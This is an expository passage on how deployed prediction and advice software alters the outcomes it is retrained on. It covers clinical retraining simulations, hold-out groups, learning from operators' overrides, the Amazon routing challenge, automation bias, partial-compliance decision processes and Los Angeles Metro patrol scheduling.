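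When clinicians always trusted the model, its false positive rate, the share of survivors it wrongly predicted would die, kept rising with each update. It rose more slowly when they trusted it less often. When outcomes were unaltered, a model updated every year did much better than one left unchanged after its first two years of data, but the unchanged model did better when outcomes were altered. Refitting on all the data so far caused less damage than refitting on only the past year's, although the past year's data would be the better choice if hospital practice had changed and predictions did not affect outcomes.

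In one test, the AUC stayed about the same while the false positive rate rose. If retraining raises every patient's predicted risk but keeps the patients in the same order, the AUC does not change, but more survivors score above the threshold. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the rise in false positives.

Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, since every trusted false alarm becomes a death. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, looked mainly at warnings that prevent deaths, using data from about 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston. To test a model that predicts death, they split the records into ten consecutive periods, trained the model on one and simulated its use in the next. They then changed the outcome from death to survival for some patients whose deaths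 the model had correctly predicted, as if treatment had saved them, and retrained the model. The share they changed, which they call the effective intervention rate, ranged from 0 to 75%. This rate multiplies compliance by the success rate of treatment, so 70% compliance with a treatment that saves half the patients gives 35%.

After each update, Vaid and colleagues reset the alert threshold so that the model still flagged 90% of the patients who died. The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), reports that after one retraining a model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, which is the share of survivors for whom it raises no alarm. In the preprint, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 with an effective intervention rate of only 5%, so false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors.

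Neglect may contribute more than prevented deaths to such a large fall. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe died of neglect. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients die, the model catches 90 of them, and its specificity is 0.44. At a 5% effective intervention rate, four or five of the 90 survive, which barely changes the share of deaths the model catches. Neglect kills about four of the 396 patients the model correctly rated as safe, which alone lowers the share to under 87%. To get back to 90%, the developer has to lower the threshold and accept many more false alarms.

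The results at higher intervention rates fit this explanation. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 0.60 with no intervention, 0.48 at a 5% rate and 0.41 at 50%. Most of the loss had occurred by the 5% rate, while the neglect rate stayed at 1% throughout. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining damages a model even without neglect, but these figures include neglect.

Using one model can also distort the data used to train another. In a second simulation, clinicians used a model that predicts acute kidney injury, and a developer later built a new model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury within three days. If clinicians acting on the first model's warnings prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, depending on how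 many injuries clinicians prevented.

In a third simulation, clinicians used both models at once, and acting on one model's prediction could make the other's out of date. When clinicians acted on 10% of correct warnings, 259 predictions became invalid, compared with 12,803 when they acted on 75%.

### Evidence from systems in use

Recent studies of software in use at hospitals are consistent with these simulations but do not isolate the effect of clinicians' responses. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* found a modest drop in the AUC of a model that predicts death after surgery. Clinicians used its output in only some of the cases, and differences between these patients and those in the training data could explain the drop. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites a study of four clinical AI systems in use, in which calibration (the match between predicted and observed risks)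 deteriorated earlier and more consistently than the ability to rank patients. Successful treatment would produce this pattern, but so would a change in the patients or in medical practice.

*Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2025 systematic review, found that models in use often had no updating strategy. If hospitals seldom retrain their models, researchers may have had few opportunities to observe the full cycle, in which a model's predictions change outcomes and the model is then retrained on them.

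Even without retraining, a model looks less accurate when people prevent the events it predicted. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated clinicians who treated more of the patients flagged by a published hospital model. The measured AUC fell as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model did not change. A hospital that saw this drop might retrain or abandon a model that was saving lives.

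According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a model can stay accurate and still be unsafe. If doctors give only palliative care to patients predicted to die, nearly all of them will die, including some whom treatment would have saved, and the model will appear highly accurate. The paper also finds that a drop in a model's ability to rank patients by risk can be a sign that using it has helped them.

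### Ways to update safely

The table compares the remedies using the invented patient group, and assumes 70% compliance and no change in the patients' underlying risk. Without the software, 400 of every 1,000 patients would have the complication.

| Strategy | Complications per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Retrain on the latest period | 330 on average |
| Retrain on the full history | About 300 in the long run |
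| Withhold scores from a random 10% and retrain on them | 274 |
| Model the treatment correctly | 260 |
| Leave the model unchanged | 260 |

Leaving the model unchanged works well here only because nothing else changes. Scotland has taken this approach with SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions for most of its population. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the health service used version 3 from 2013 to 2023 without updating it, and planned to run version 4 without repeated updates. In tests on past records, a version trained once stayed accurate for the next three years. But version 4 was trained on records from 2013 to 2018, when family doctors could already see version 3's scores, so its estimates may reflect how doctors responded to those scores.

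Other models have deteriorated over time. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe a nine-year study of kidney injury models whose ranking of patients held up while their calibration drifted. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found an average calibration error of 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 without retraining. This study was a simulation on past records, so it could not include any effect of staff acting on the forecasts.

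Retraining on the full history delays the problem. Suppose the developer starts with one period of records from before the software, when the risk was 40%. At 70% compliance, the average risk across all records falls to 33% after one period of alerts, 31% after two and 29.5% after three, and then the alerts stop. The average returns to about 30% each time alerts switch on or off, so in the long run about 30% of patients have the complication. Old records also become less relevant as medicine changes. A fall from 40% to 26% could mean that the alerts are preventing complications or that the patients are healthier, and the developer cannot tell which from the outcomes alone.

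Developers can also exclude from the new training data every patient the model flagged. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, this worked almost as well as removing exactly the false deaths. But it leaves no new data on the patients most likely to need treatment, so the model effectively stays unchanged for those patients.

Some updating methods limit how much worse a model can get. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that continually adjusts a model and guarantees that its average prediction error will not exceed the original's by more than a chosen margin. In a test on lung disease, the AUC rose from 0.904 to about 0.925. But the guarantee applies to recorded outcomes. In the example, cutting the group's predicted risk from 40% to 26% would reduce the error measured on records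 from the alert period, but it would also turn off the alerts.

A developer who knows how well the treatment works can correct for its effect on the recorded outcomes. With 70% compliance and a treatment that lowers risk by 20 percentage points, the alerts lower the group's risk by 14 points, and adding those 14 points to the recorded 26% gives the original 40%. Ansari and colleagues derive such a correction for several measures of accuracy, and it recovered the true values in their simulations. The correction requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to get from a log because of confounding.

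Adding treatment to the model's inputs can make the problem worse. Suppose half of the group has a 60% risk and half a 20% risk, and clinicians can tell the two halves apart but the software cannot. They treat all of the sicker half and two-fifths of the others, so compliance is still 70%. Complications then occur in 24% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones. The retrained model therefore estimates that treatment raises risk and that the group's untreated risk is only 20%, so it stops the alerts. For the same reason, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against retraining only on patients who received a score but no treatment. Vaid and colleagues tried adding an input that recorded whether clinicians had acted on a prediction, but the model relied on it too heavily and did worse on later patients.

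I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that Vaid and colleagues recommend that developers simulate each updating strategy at every hospital that will use the model, and that hospitals track how and when predictions influence care.

### Withholding scores from some patients

The remaining remedy is a hold-out group, which resembles the random withholding of advice about blood tests in the previous section. The software produces no score for a random set of patients, and the developer retrains the model only on those patients' outcomes. In Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' example of a pre-eclampsia score, the software would not calculate a score for women in the group at their first scan, and doctors would decide whether to prescribe aspirin by following the best practice available without the score.

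In the invented group, withholding scores from 100 of the 1,000 patients leads to 14 extra complications (40 instead of 26), but it gives the developer an unbiased estimate of the 40% risk. The group without scores must be large enough to make that estimate reliable. If it has 100 patients, there is about a 1.5% chance that fewer than 30% have the complication and the alerts stop by mistake. If it has 20, the chance is about 13%.

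Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the total cost of a hold-out group of the best size grows no faster than *N*^(2/3), where *N* is the population size. At that rate, a population eight times as large would have about four times the total cost and half the cost per person. The cost per person does not fall in this way for strategies that leave a constant bias in the scores.

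As with any advice randomised case by case, clinicians may carry over what they learn from the scores to patients who have none.

The ethical objection is that a doctor with access to a useful score should use it for the patient in front of them, because withholding it puts that patient at risk for the benefit of others. Ansari and colleagues add that once clinicians routinely use software, its use becomes the standard of care, and patients without a score may get less attention than they need.

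Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, reply that giving every patient a score also harms patients. Later versions of the model become less accurate for everyone, and high-risk patients may miss treatment because the model underestimates their risk. Patients in the hold-out group, who get no score, can still have any treatment their doctor would otherwise offer.

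This reply is convincing against naive updating, which leads to 330 complications per 1,000 in the example, compared with 274 for the hold-out group. It is weaker against leaving the model unchanged, which leads to 260. Withholding scores is justified only if the unchanged model would become inaccurate enough to cause more harm than the 14 extra complications per 1,000 from using a hold-out group.

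Asking for consent would answer part of the objection, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, and a model trained on them may be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. Chislett and colleagues also consider withholding scores from whole hospitals chosen at random. Doctors at each hospital could then treat all their patients alike, but the quality of care would depend on where people live, and a few hospitals might not represent the country. Chislett and colleagues say a hold-out group may be unjustifiable if going without a score could cause direct harm, even if every patient in the group volunteered.

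## Using operators' overrides as training data

The software logs an override immediately, but outcomes can take months to appear and may have been affected by the advice itself. When a clinician rejects a recommendation and does something else, the log shows what a trained person thought the software should have advised, and a developer could retrain it to advise that next time.

Singh and colleagues argue for using overrides as training data by comparing them with the data used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training chatbots. In that method, people compare two answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer they prefer. An override is also a comparison, because the clinician saw the recommendation *r* and preferred another action, *a*. Singh and colleagues argue that it is more informative because the person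 comparing is an expert, the choice affects a real patient, and the outcome becomes known later. The clinician may also choose something the software would never have proposed. Small changes are especially useful. For example, if the software recommends starting a drug at 10 mg and the clinician prescribes 5 mg, the drug was probably right and the dose too high.

### What a model learns by imitation

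This reasoning assumes that the operator departed from the advice because it was wrong. Suppose software recommends sector A to rangers on 100 mornings, and they go to sector B on 60 of them. On 25 of those 60 mornings the track to A is flooded, on 20 an informant has phoned in a tip about B, and on 15 the team dislikes the long drive. A model that imitates the rangers' most common choice, without knowing their reasons, will recommend B every morning. If the developer removes the flooded mornings from the data, A becomes the most common choice, on 40 of the remaining 75 mornings, and the model will recommend A every morning, including those with tips. To recommend B only on the 20 mornings with tips, the model would need the tips as an input.

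A model that cannot represent the operator's reasons may also misjudge what the operator wants. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, simulated a factory planner who maximises total return but never lets a plant make more than five products. They then tried to recover the planner's priorities from 500 production plans. A model without the five-product limit gave total return the same weight as two goals the planner did not have. When the model could include limits on the number of products, it gave total return a weight of about 49 and each of the other goals a weight of 1. But their list of possible rules included the planner's actual rule, and a developer studying real operators may not think to include the right one.

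Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five kinds according to their cause, and propose a different update for each:

| Kind | Why the clinician departs from the advice | What to update | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something about the patient that the software does not | The model's inputs | The patient admits to not taking a medicine |
| Judgment | Has the same information but disagrees | The reward model | An experienced doctor declines a drug because of a high potassium level |
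| Workflow | Agrees, but lacks time, staff or tools | Nothing; discard the override | No time to counsel the patient at this visit |
| Protocol | Must follow an institution's rule | The description of the organisation | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice | The estimate of the clinician's skill | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug |

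Clinicians don't label their overrides by kind, so software has to infer the kind from what they did instead, their past overrides, their colleagues' responses and any reason they gave. Singh and colleagues suggest recording a probability for each kind, because many cases will be unclear. The five kinds also don't cover every motive. If a ranger team overrides a recommendation because it dislikes the long drive, the override fits none of them well. If the software classified such overrides as judgment, the reward model would learn that B is the better sector.

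### Weighting overrides by skill

Singh and colleagues' main example is the heart-failure drug mentioned earlier, an SGLT2 inhibitor that lowers the risk of hospitalisation by about 26%. Of 50 primary care doctors, 35 decline to start it because they doubt their own skill. These doctors need support, but a model that treats each override as evidence against the drug rates it as a poor recommendation and stops suggesting it, even for the other 15 doctors' patients. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias, in which correct but difficult advice disappears because many of the people who receive it cannot carry it out.

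Their remedy is to give more weight to skilled clinicians. Leaving out the patient's condition and the payment contract, which also affect the values, the formula is

P(*a* preferred to *r*) = σ(β × [*R*(*a*) − *R*(*r*)]), where β = β₀ + β₁κ

*R* is the value of an action, and κ is the clinician's skill at that kind of task, from 0 to 1. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Suppose the drug is worth one unit more than a referral to a cardiologist, β₀ is 0.5 and β₁ is 3. A fully skilled clinician would then override the recommendation 3% of the time, and a clinician with no skill would override it 38% of the time.

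In training, β also sets how much each clinician's choice counts. Singh and colleagues give the 35 doctors a skill of about 0.2. If the other 15 have a skill of 0.9, each override counts 1.1 and each acceptance counts 3.2. The overrides then total 38.5 and the acceptances 48, so the model keeps recommending the drug. If β₁ were 1 instead of 3, the totals would be 24.5 and 21, and the model would stop recommending it. The correction so depends on numbers that a developer has to choose or estimate.

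The formula also treats a lack of skill as randomness. Under it, even the least skilled clinicians override good advice less than half the time. In another hypothetical example from Singh and colleagues, 80% of early-career nurse practitioners decline the drug. People who are nervous about a treatment avoid it consistently, but the formula can produce an override rate above 50% only if the treatment is worth less than the alternative.

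The developer has to estimate skill too, and Singh and colleagues do this partly from the overrides. Their system fits the reward model, rates clinicians by how well that model predicts their choices, refits the model using those ratings as weights, and repeats. If everyone started with the same rating, the first reward model would favor declining the drug, as 35 of the doctors did. It would predict their choices well, so the system would rate them as skilled and the 15 who accepted the advice as unskilled.

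Singh and colleagues recognise that this process can settle on a bias that clinicians share. They therefore base the first ratings on credentials and experience, and reject a finished model if the actions it ranks higher are associated with worse patient outcomes. This check has to account for confounding. The extra weight given to experience also reinforces any bad habit that the most experienced clinicians share.

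Once the system stops making a recommendation, operators can no longer accept or override it, so the log contains nothing that would lead the system to make it again. The override rate may fall, which looks like success. Singh and colleagues propose occasionally testing low-ranked recommendations, comparing the system's advice with clinical guidelines, and monitoring what it has stopped recommending.

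All of this is still a proposal. Singh and colleagues work for Altitude, a company deploying such a system, and their paper reports no validation. They write that tests are under way. The numbers in their examples are illustrative.

### The Amazon routing challenge

In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, a public competition in learning from operators' choices. Teams had to predict the order in which experienced drivers would visit their stops. According to *Amazon Last Mile Routing* (MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, 2021), such drivers consider the traffic, parking and customer availability they expect.

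Merchán and colleagues describe 6,112 training routes, averaging 148 stops, and 3,072 test routes. Each stop belongs to one of Amazon's planning zones. The training routes are graded high, medium or low quality, based on measures of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity, and all the test routes are graded high. Shao and Cheng (2023), in *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics*, count 2,718 high, 3,292 medium and 102 low grades. They say that drivers gave the grades, which does not match the account by Merchán and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon.

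A proposed route scores 0 if it matches the driver's order exactly, and higher scores are worse. The score multiplies two measures. One, called sequence deviation, checks whether stops that are consecutive in the proposed order were also consecutive in the driver's:

SD = 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ(|*p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁| − 1)

Here *n* is the number of stops and *p*ᵢ is the position, in the driver's order, of the *i*th proposed stop. With five stops, swapping the third and fourth gives 0.2. The other measure is roughly the average travel time per edit needed to turn one order into the other, so swapping two neighbouring houses gives a lower value than swapping stops across town.

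Cook, Held and Helsgaun report in *Just Passing Through* that the competition drew 2,285 participants and 45 final submissions. They won the $100,000 first prize with a score of 0.0248, and the next two teams scored 0.0353 and 0.0391. Their program, described in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021), searches for a fast route that obeys rules they had found in the drivers' routes. Drivers mostly finish one zone before starting the next, and they tend to take zones in the order of their codes, for example D1, D2, D3, then C3, C2, C1. For each new route, the program also looks up the past route with the most zones in common and uses its zone order. The organisers allowed 12 hours for training, and the program used 109 seconds.

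The second and third teams also combined route optimisation with zones. The second team's report, *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023), says that the team's machine-learning models could not beat these simpler methods and attributes this to the small sample of about 6,000 routes. With so few routes, most houses appear only once, so a model can learn how drivers move between zones but not which houses have awkward entrances.

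One route shows why matching drivers and minimising travel time are different targets. The University of Waterloo's *JPT Optimization*, the winning team's web page about its method, follows a van from a depot in Renton, Washington, to 127 stops. By Amazon's estimates, the driver's order takes 12,431 seconds of driving and the fastest order takes 11,788, nearly 11 minutes less. The fastest route leaves a zone partway through to serve a stop in another. But packages for the same zone probably share a bag, so a driver who finishes a zone can fold the bag away and has fewer packages to search through. If that saves more than about five seconds a stop, the driver's order is quicker overall. Neither the driving time nor the similarity score would measure that saving.

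The same conflict appears in the averages for 1,107 training routes with a high grade and no failed deliveries:

| Order of stops | Driving time (seconds) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest possible | 10,853 | 0.0703 |
| Fastest that finishes each zone before the next | 11,235 | 0.0487 |
| Fastest that also takes the zones in the driver's order | 11,725 | 0.0051 |
| The driver's own | 12,250 | 0 |

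Each step towards the driver's order adds driving time. But a program that knew the drivers' order of zones could choose the fastest order of houses within each zone and still get within 0.0051 of a perfect score. The order within zones therefore hardly affects the score, although it accounts for 525 of the 1,397 extra seconds drivers spend. Knowledge of parking and entrances would probably matter most within zones, so the competition gave little credit for learning it.

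The order of zones, which matters far more to the score, may not come from the drivers at all. The data leave out the routes Amazon had planned, so Cook and colleagues cannot tell how much their program imitates drivers and how much it imitates Amazon's software. The competition therefore tested how well a program can predict operators' actions, including when they followed recommendations, rather than how well it can learn from overrides.

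A system trained to imitate drivers also copies their lapses. By the estimated times, the drivers on these 1,107 routes missed 647 delivery windows, about as many as a program that ignored the windows. When Cook and colleagues made their best program respect the windows, its score worsened from 0.0199 to 0.0215. A company that promised customers a delivery time would presumably still prefer the version that respects the windows.

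In *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences*, Mesa, Montoya and colleagues (2024) treat travel time and similarity to past routes as separate goals. Their program offers a manager several routes that balance the two differently. In one example, the fastest route it found takes 172 minutes and the route in Amazon's records takes 177. A compromise route takes 174.5 minutes and stays closer to the recorded order than the fastest route does.

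### When operators accept wrong advice

How strongly an acceptance indicates good advice depends on how selective the operator is. Suppose a clinician accepts 90% of good recommendations and 30% of bad ones. An acceptance triples the odds that a recommendation was good, and an override divides them by seven. Singh and colleagues describe another clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them. If she accepts good and bad ones equally often, her acceptances carry no information about quality, but a model that simply counts acceptances and overrides would still treat each acceptance as an endorsement. Accepting a system's advice without weighing it against other evidence is called automation bias.

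In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would notice outcomes that contradicted an AI's classification. In two experiments with 223 physicians in total, each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. The instructions said that an AI had classified 30 of the patients as having high sensitivity to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient had recovered. The classification was wrong, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both classes.

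In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, in both the "high sensitivity" class and the other class. The 105 physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients but only 56% of the others, which left many patients without a drug that would have improved their chances. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both classes, but their average ratings were 70 for the "high sensitivity" class and 51 for the other.

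In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47, respectively, when the correct rating was 0.

A shortage of evidence may explain part of this. In the first experiment, the physicians left only about 3 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, so they saw little of what happened without the drug. In the second, they left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, enough to notice that most recovered anyway, but the physicians still thought the drug worked.

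The participants may also have had good reason to defer to the AI. They knew nothing about the disease, they were not told whether anyone had validated the classification, and doctors normally do well to trust established systems. Vinas and colleagues say that their results cannot separate bias from reasonable deference. They recruited participants online and relied on them to state their profession truthfully. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover, and no group of physicians worked without the classification, so it is unclear how much of the overrating in the second experiment came from the AI. The result is also weak evidence of how common uncritical acceptance is in hospitals, where clinicians reject a large share of medication alerts.

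### Choosing a training target

Suppose a developer had a log of the first experiment. A model trained on the physicians' choices would repeat the old software's mistake of recommending the drug less often for patients in the "low sensitivity" class. A model trained on recoveries could make the same mistake if it ignored which patients were treated. About 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them got the drug. Comparing treated with untreated patients in each class would show that the drug raises the recovery rate by 50 percentage points in both. In the second experiment, the same comparison would show that the drug has no effect, but a model trained on the physicians' choices would still recommend it.

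The comparison is free of confounding because the physicians knew only each patient's class. Real clinicians usually know more, which makes outcomes harder to interpret but lets a model learn more from their choices.

Training on the operator's choice is defensible when the aim is to predict what operators will do. Shao and Cheng point out that the way workers pack a van depends on the planned route. If drivers will change the order of the zones anyway, a plan that anticipates their order at least puts the right bags within reach. Operators' choices can also stand in for outcomes that are rare, slow or unrecorded, if there is other evidence that the operators are usually right. It is better if they decide before seeing the recommendation, because if they accept the old model's advice, the new model may learn to imitate the old one.

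Training on outcomes is defensible when nearly every case has an outcome, the outcome covers what the organisation cares about, and the log allows a fair comparison between actions, either because the advice was randomised or because the log fully records what operators knew. Driving time, for example, is an incomplete measure for a delivery company because it leaves out the time drivers spend looking for packages.

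Developers can use both operators' choices and the outcomes, but the simple method of imitating only the choices that turned out well goes wrong. Suppose clinicians refer 60 patients with mild heart failure to a cardiologist, and 10% of them end up in hospital. They start the drug in 40 patients with severe heart failure, and 30% of those patients end up in hospital. Removing the bad outcomes leaves 54 referrals and 28 prescriptions, so the share of referrals rises from 60% to 66%, even if the drug would have helped every patient. Amazon's quality grades could have a similar effect if drivers in easy neighbourhoods earned more high grades.

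A sounder approach is to use overrides to identify possible changes and outcomes to decide between them. If experienced clinicians keep halving a recommended dose, the developer can select patients for whom clinicians consider both doses acceptable, have the software recommend the full dose for a random half of them and the halved dose for the rest, and compare how the two groups do. This is practical for changes that come up often enough to produce a clear result. For rare overrides, the developer will usually have to ask the operators why they made them.

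## Choosing advice that will be followed only part of the time

Even when a developer knows what every action would achieve, the best action can be bad advice if the operator is likely to abandon it halfway. Suppose a park can send a team on a safe patrol near its post, worth 5 points, or on a deep patrol, worth 10 if the team completes it. A team that turns back midway through the deep patrol scores −10, because it has used two days and a tank of fuel without checking anything. Without software, teams choose the safe patrol, and if they do end up deep in the park, they habitually turn back.

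Now suppose the software advises the deep patrol, first at the post and again midway. If teams follow each piece of advice with probability θ, the compliance rate, there are three possible outcomes:

- The team stays on the safe patrol, with probability 1 − θ, and scores 5.
- It sets out and turns back, with probability θ(1 − θ), and scores −10.
- It completes the deep patrol, with probability θ², and scores 10.

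The average score is

5(1 − θ) − 10θ(1 − θ) + 10θ² = 20θ² − 15θ + 5

The average score falls from 10 at full compliance to 2.5 at 50% compliance, half of what the teams would have scored without advice. The deep patrol is better advice than the safe one only if compliance is above 75%.

### Markov decision processes

Researchers usually describe a series of decisions like this one as a Markov decision process. It has five parts:

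- the states an operator can be in, such as at the post or midway
- the actions available in each state
- the probability that each action leads to each possible next state
- the reward for each step
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less (with a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value)

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the operator got there. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. To find the best one, a program calculates what each state is worth if the operator acts well from then on:

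*V*(*s*) = the largest *Q*(*s*, *a*) among the available actions

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, plus the discounted value of the next state. With full compliance, being midway through the deep patrol is worth 10, so the team should set out.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet add the operator's habits to this process. In their model,

behaviour = θ × advised policy + (1 − θ) × baseline behaviour

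and the value of a state becomes

*V*(*s*) = θ × the largest *Q*(*s*, *a*) + (1 − θ) × *Q*(*s*, baseline action)

Being midway is now worth 10θ − 10(1 − θ), or 20θ − 10 points. The software should send a team there only if this value exceeds the 5 points from a safe patrol, which again requires compliance above 75%. Once a team is midway, the best advice is always to carry on.

### What the model implies

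The problem is no harder to solve than an ordinary decision process. The developer treats each recommendation as an action that has the consequences of the advised action with probability θ and the consequences of habit otherwise, and then uses standard methods. It follows that the best advice can be fixed and deterministic. The software does not need to randomise, or to keep track of whether the operator followed its earlier advice. (A developer may still want to randomise in order to learn from the log.)

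As compliance θ changes, the best advice stays the same over a range of values and then switches, as it does at 75% in the patrol example. The developer can always ignore partial compliance over some range just below full compliance, but that range can be tiny.

If the software adjusts its advice to the compliance rate θ, the expected result is never worse than the baseline, because the software can always recommend what operators already do. Higher compliance also never makes the expected result worse, because the software can reproduce the effect of lower compliance. For example, if an operator follows 80% of advice, the software can match the expected result for one who follows 60% by giving the same advice three-quarters of the time and recommending what the operator already does the rest of the time.

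Neither guarantee holds for advice designed for full compliance. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any compliance rate between 0 and 100%, such advice can do arbitrarily worse than the baseline in some problems. Their proof uses a process with five states. The baseline leads to a state that yields 1 point per period forever. The software recommends a detour that earns a single bonus of 0.1 and then leads to the same state, but an operator who reverts to habit on the detour loses 1 point per period forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the baseline is worth about 98 points. Following the advice completely adds 0.1, while following it 90% of the time subtracts about 17.6. The advice beats the baseline only if compliance is above 99.95%.

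Partial compliance can also help if the software's plan is poor. Suppose that rangers who deviate midway through the deep patrol take an old trail worth 30 points, which is missing from the software's model, instead of turning back. At 60% compliance, advising the deep patrol then yields an average of 12.8 points, more than the 10 from full compliance or the 5 from habit. The advice leads the rangers somewhere they would not have gone by habit, and from there their habits earn more than following the advice would. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that partial compliance cannot improve on full compliance if the software's plan is already the best one under full compliance.

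When a decision does not affect later ones, as when unrelated patients are treated one after another, compliance changes how much the advice achieves but not which advice is best. This holds only if people who reject the advice do what they would have done without it. In the Kallus example described earlier, some patients responded to a recommendation by taking a different treatment, and the best advice differed from the best action even for a single decision.

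### How much it matters in simulations

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet tested the model on two small problems from earlier research. In one, an operator decides each period whether to repair a machine that is wearing out. The machine earns 20 points per period while it works, 18 during a normal repair, 10 during a long one and nothing when broken. In the other, a clinician chooses a low, medium or high dose for a patient in any of five health states. Higher doses keep patients alive longer, but lower doses earn more points because they are less invasive. The table shows the most the software could lose by assuming full compliance instead of giving the best advice for the actual compliance rate.

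| Problem | Baseline behaviour | Largest loss | Where full-compliance advice is still best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Never repair | 13.34% | Compliance of at least 88% |
| Machine | Repair only after a breakdown | 4.01% | Loss of about 0.5% at most above 35% |
| Patient | Always a low dose | 6.52% | At least 82% |
| Patient | Always a medium dose | 0.97% | At least 51% |
| Patient | Always a high dose | Close to 0% | At least 20% |

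The losses are much smaller than the unlimited ones in the proof, and they depend heavily on the baseline, which is what clinicians do when they ignore the advice. With full compliance, the best plan gives a high dose in the three sickest states. If the baseline is also a high dose, ignoring the advice does little harm to the patients most at risk. If it is a low dose, the software has to plan for sick patients being undertreated. A real system would probably gain less from adjusting for partial compliance, because the simulated operators behaved exactly as the model assumes and the software planned with their true habits and compliance rate.

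### Ticket inspections in Los Angeles

Operators can also deviate from a plan unintentionally. For example, Los Angeles sheriff's officers inspecting Metro tickets missed their trains when they were interrupted. Their scheduling software, TRUSTS, originally gave them only a fixed list of trains and stations. In *Game-theoretic randomization for security patrolling with dynamic execution uncertainty*, Jiang, Yin and colleagues (2013) replaced the list with a Markov decision process. Delle Fave and colleagues later tested the new system on the trains.

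A state in this process is a station and a time. From each state, officers can check tickets in the station or board a train. Every check has some probability of a delay, which leaves the officers in the same station or on the same train later than planned. The plan covers all stations and times, including those officers reach only when something has gone wrong.

The inspections have to be random, unlike the advice in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, because riders react to them. The Metro had no ticket barriers. In the Metro model, a rider buys a $1.50 ticket only if the expected fine is at least as high, so a $100 fine requires at least a 1.5% chance of inspection. Riders who knew which trains the officers would take could travel free on the others. The software therefore calculates how often officers should take each action in each state, and draws a plan at random to match those frequencies.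 A phone app shows the officers their next steps. If they are delayed, they enter their location and the app shows the plan from that station and time.

In simulations of six teams on the Red Line, the researchers raised the probability of a ten-minute delay at each check from 0 to 25%. Revenue fell by 75.4% if officers abandoned a fixed schedule after the first delay and by 37.0% if they continued at random, but by only 3.6% with the new plan. Even a 5% chance of delay raised the share of riders evading fares from 11.2% to 74.3% when officers gave up after a delay. The simulated riders all knew the exact odds of an inspection and stopped paying as soon as those odds fell below 1.5%, whereas real riders would react more slowly.

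The field test took place on the Blue Line over 21 weekdays in the summer of 2013. A pair of officers patrolled for up to two hours a day, following TRUSTS on 11 days and randomly chosen actions on the other 10, without knowing which they were following. Because nobody knew beforehand how often delays would occur or how long they would last, the researchers solved many versions of the problem with different delays and used the plan with the best worst-case result.

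| | TRUSTS | Random actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fare evaders caught per half-hour | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Passengers checked per half-hour | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| New plans requested after a delay | 18 | 16 |
| New plans requested by choice | 0 | 8 |

Officers asked for a new plan after a delay more than once a day on average, so the contingency plans were useful in practice. But the test does not show how much better they are than a fixed schedule, because both kinds of schedule in the test could adapt to delays. The sheriff's department had seen fixed schedules fail and advised against testing them again.

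Officers caught more fare evaders under TRUSTS because it sent them to busier trains and stations, where they checked more passengers. With either schedule, about 16% of the passengers they checked were evading the fare. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that posting officers at the most crowded places might have done as well over such a short period, though riders would eventually have learned to avoid them. The researchers also treated each half-hour as an independent observation, but half-hours on the same day had the same officers and similar crowds, so the result is less certain than their statistical tests indicate.

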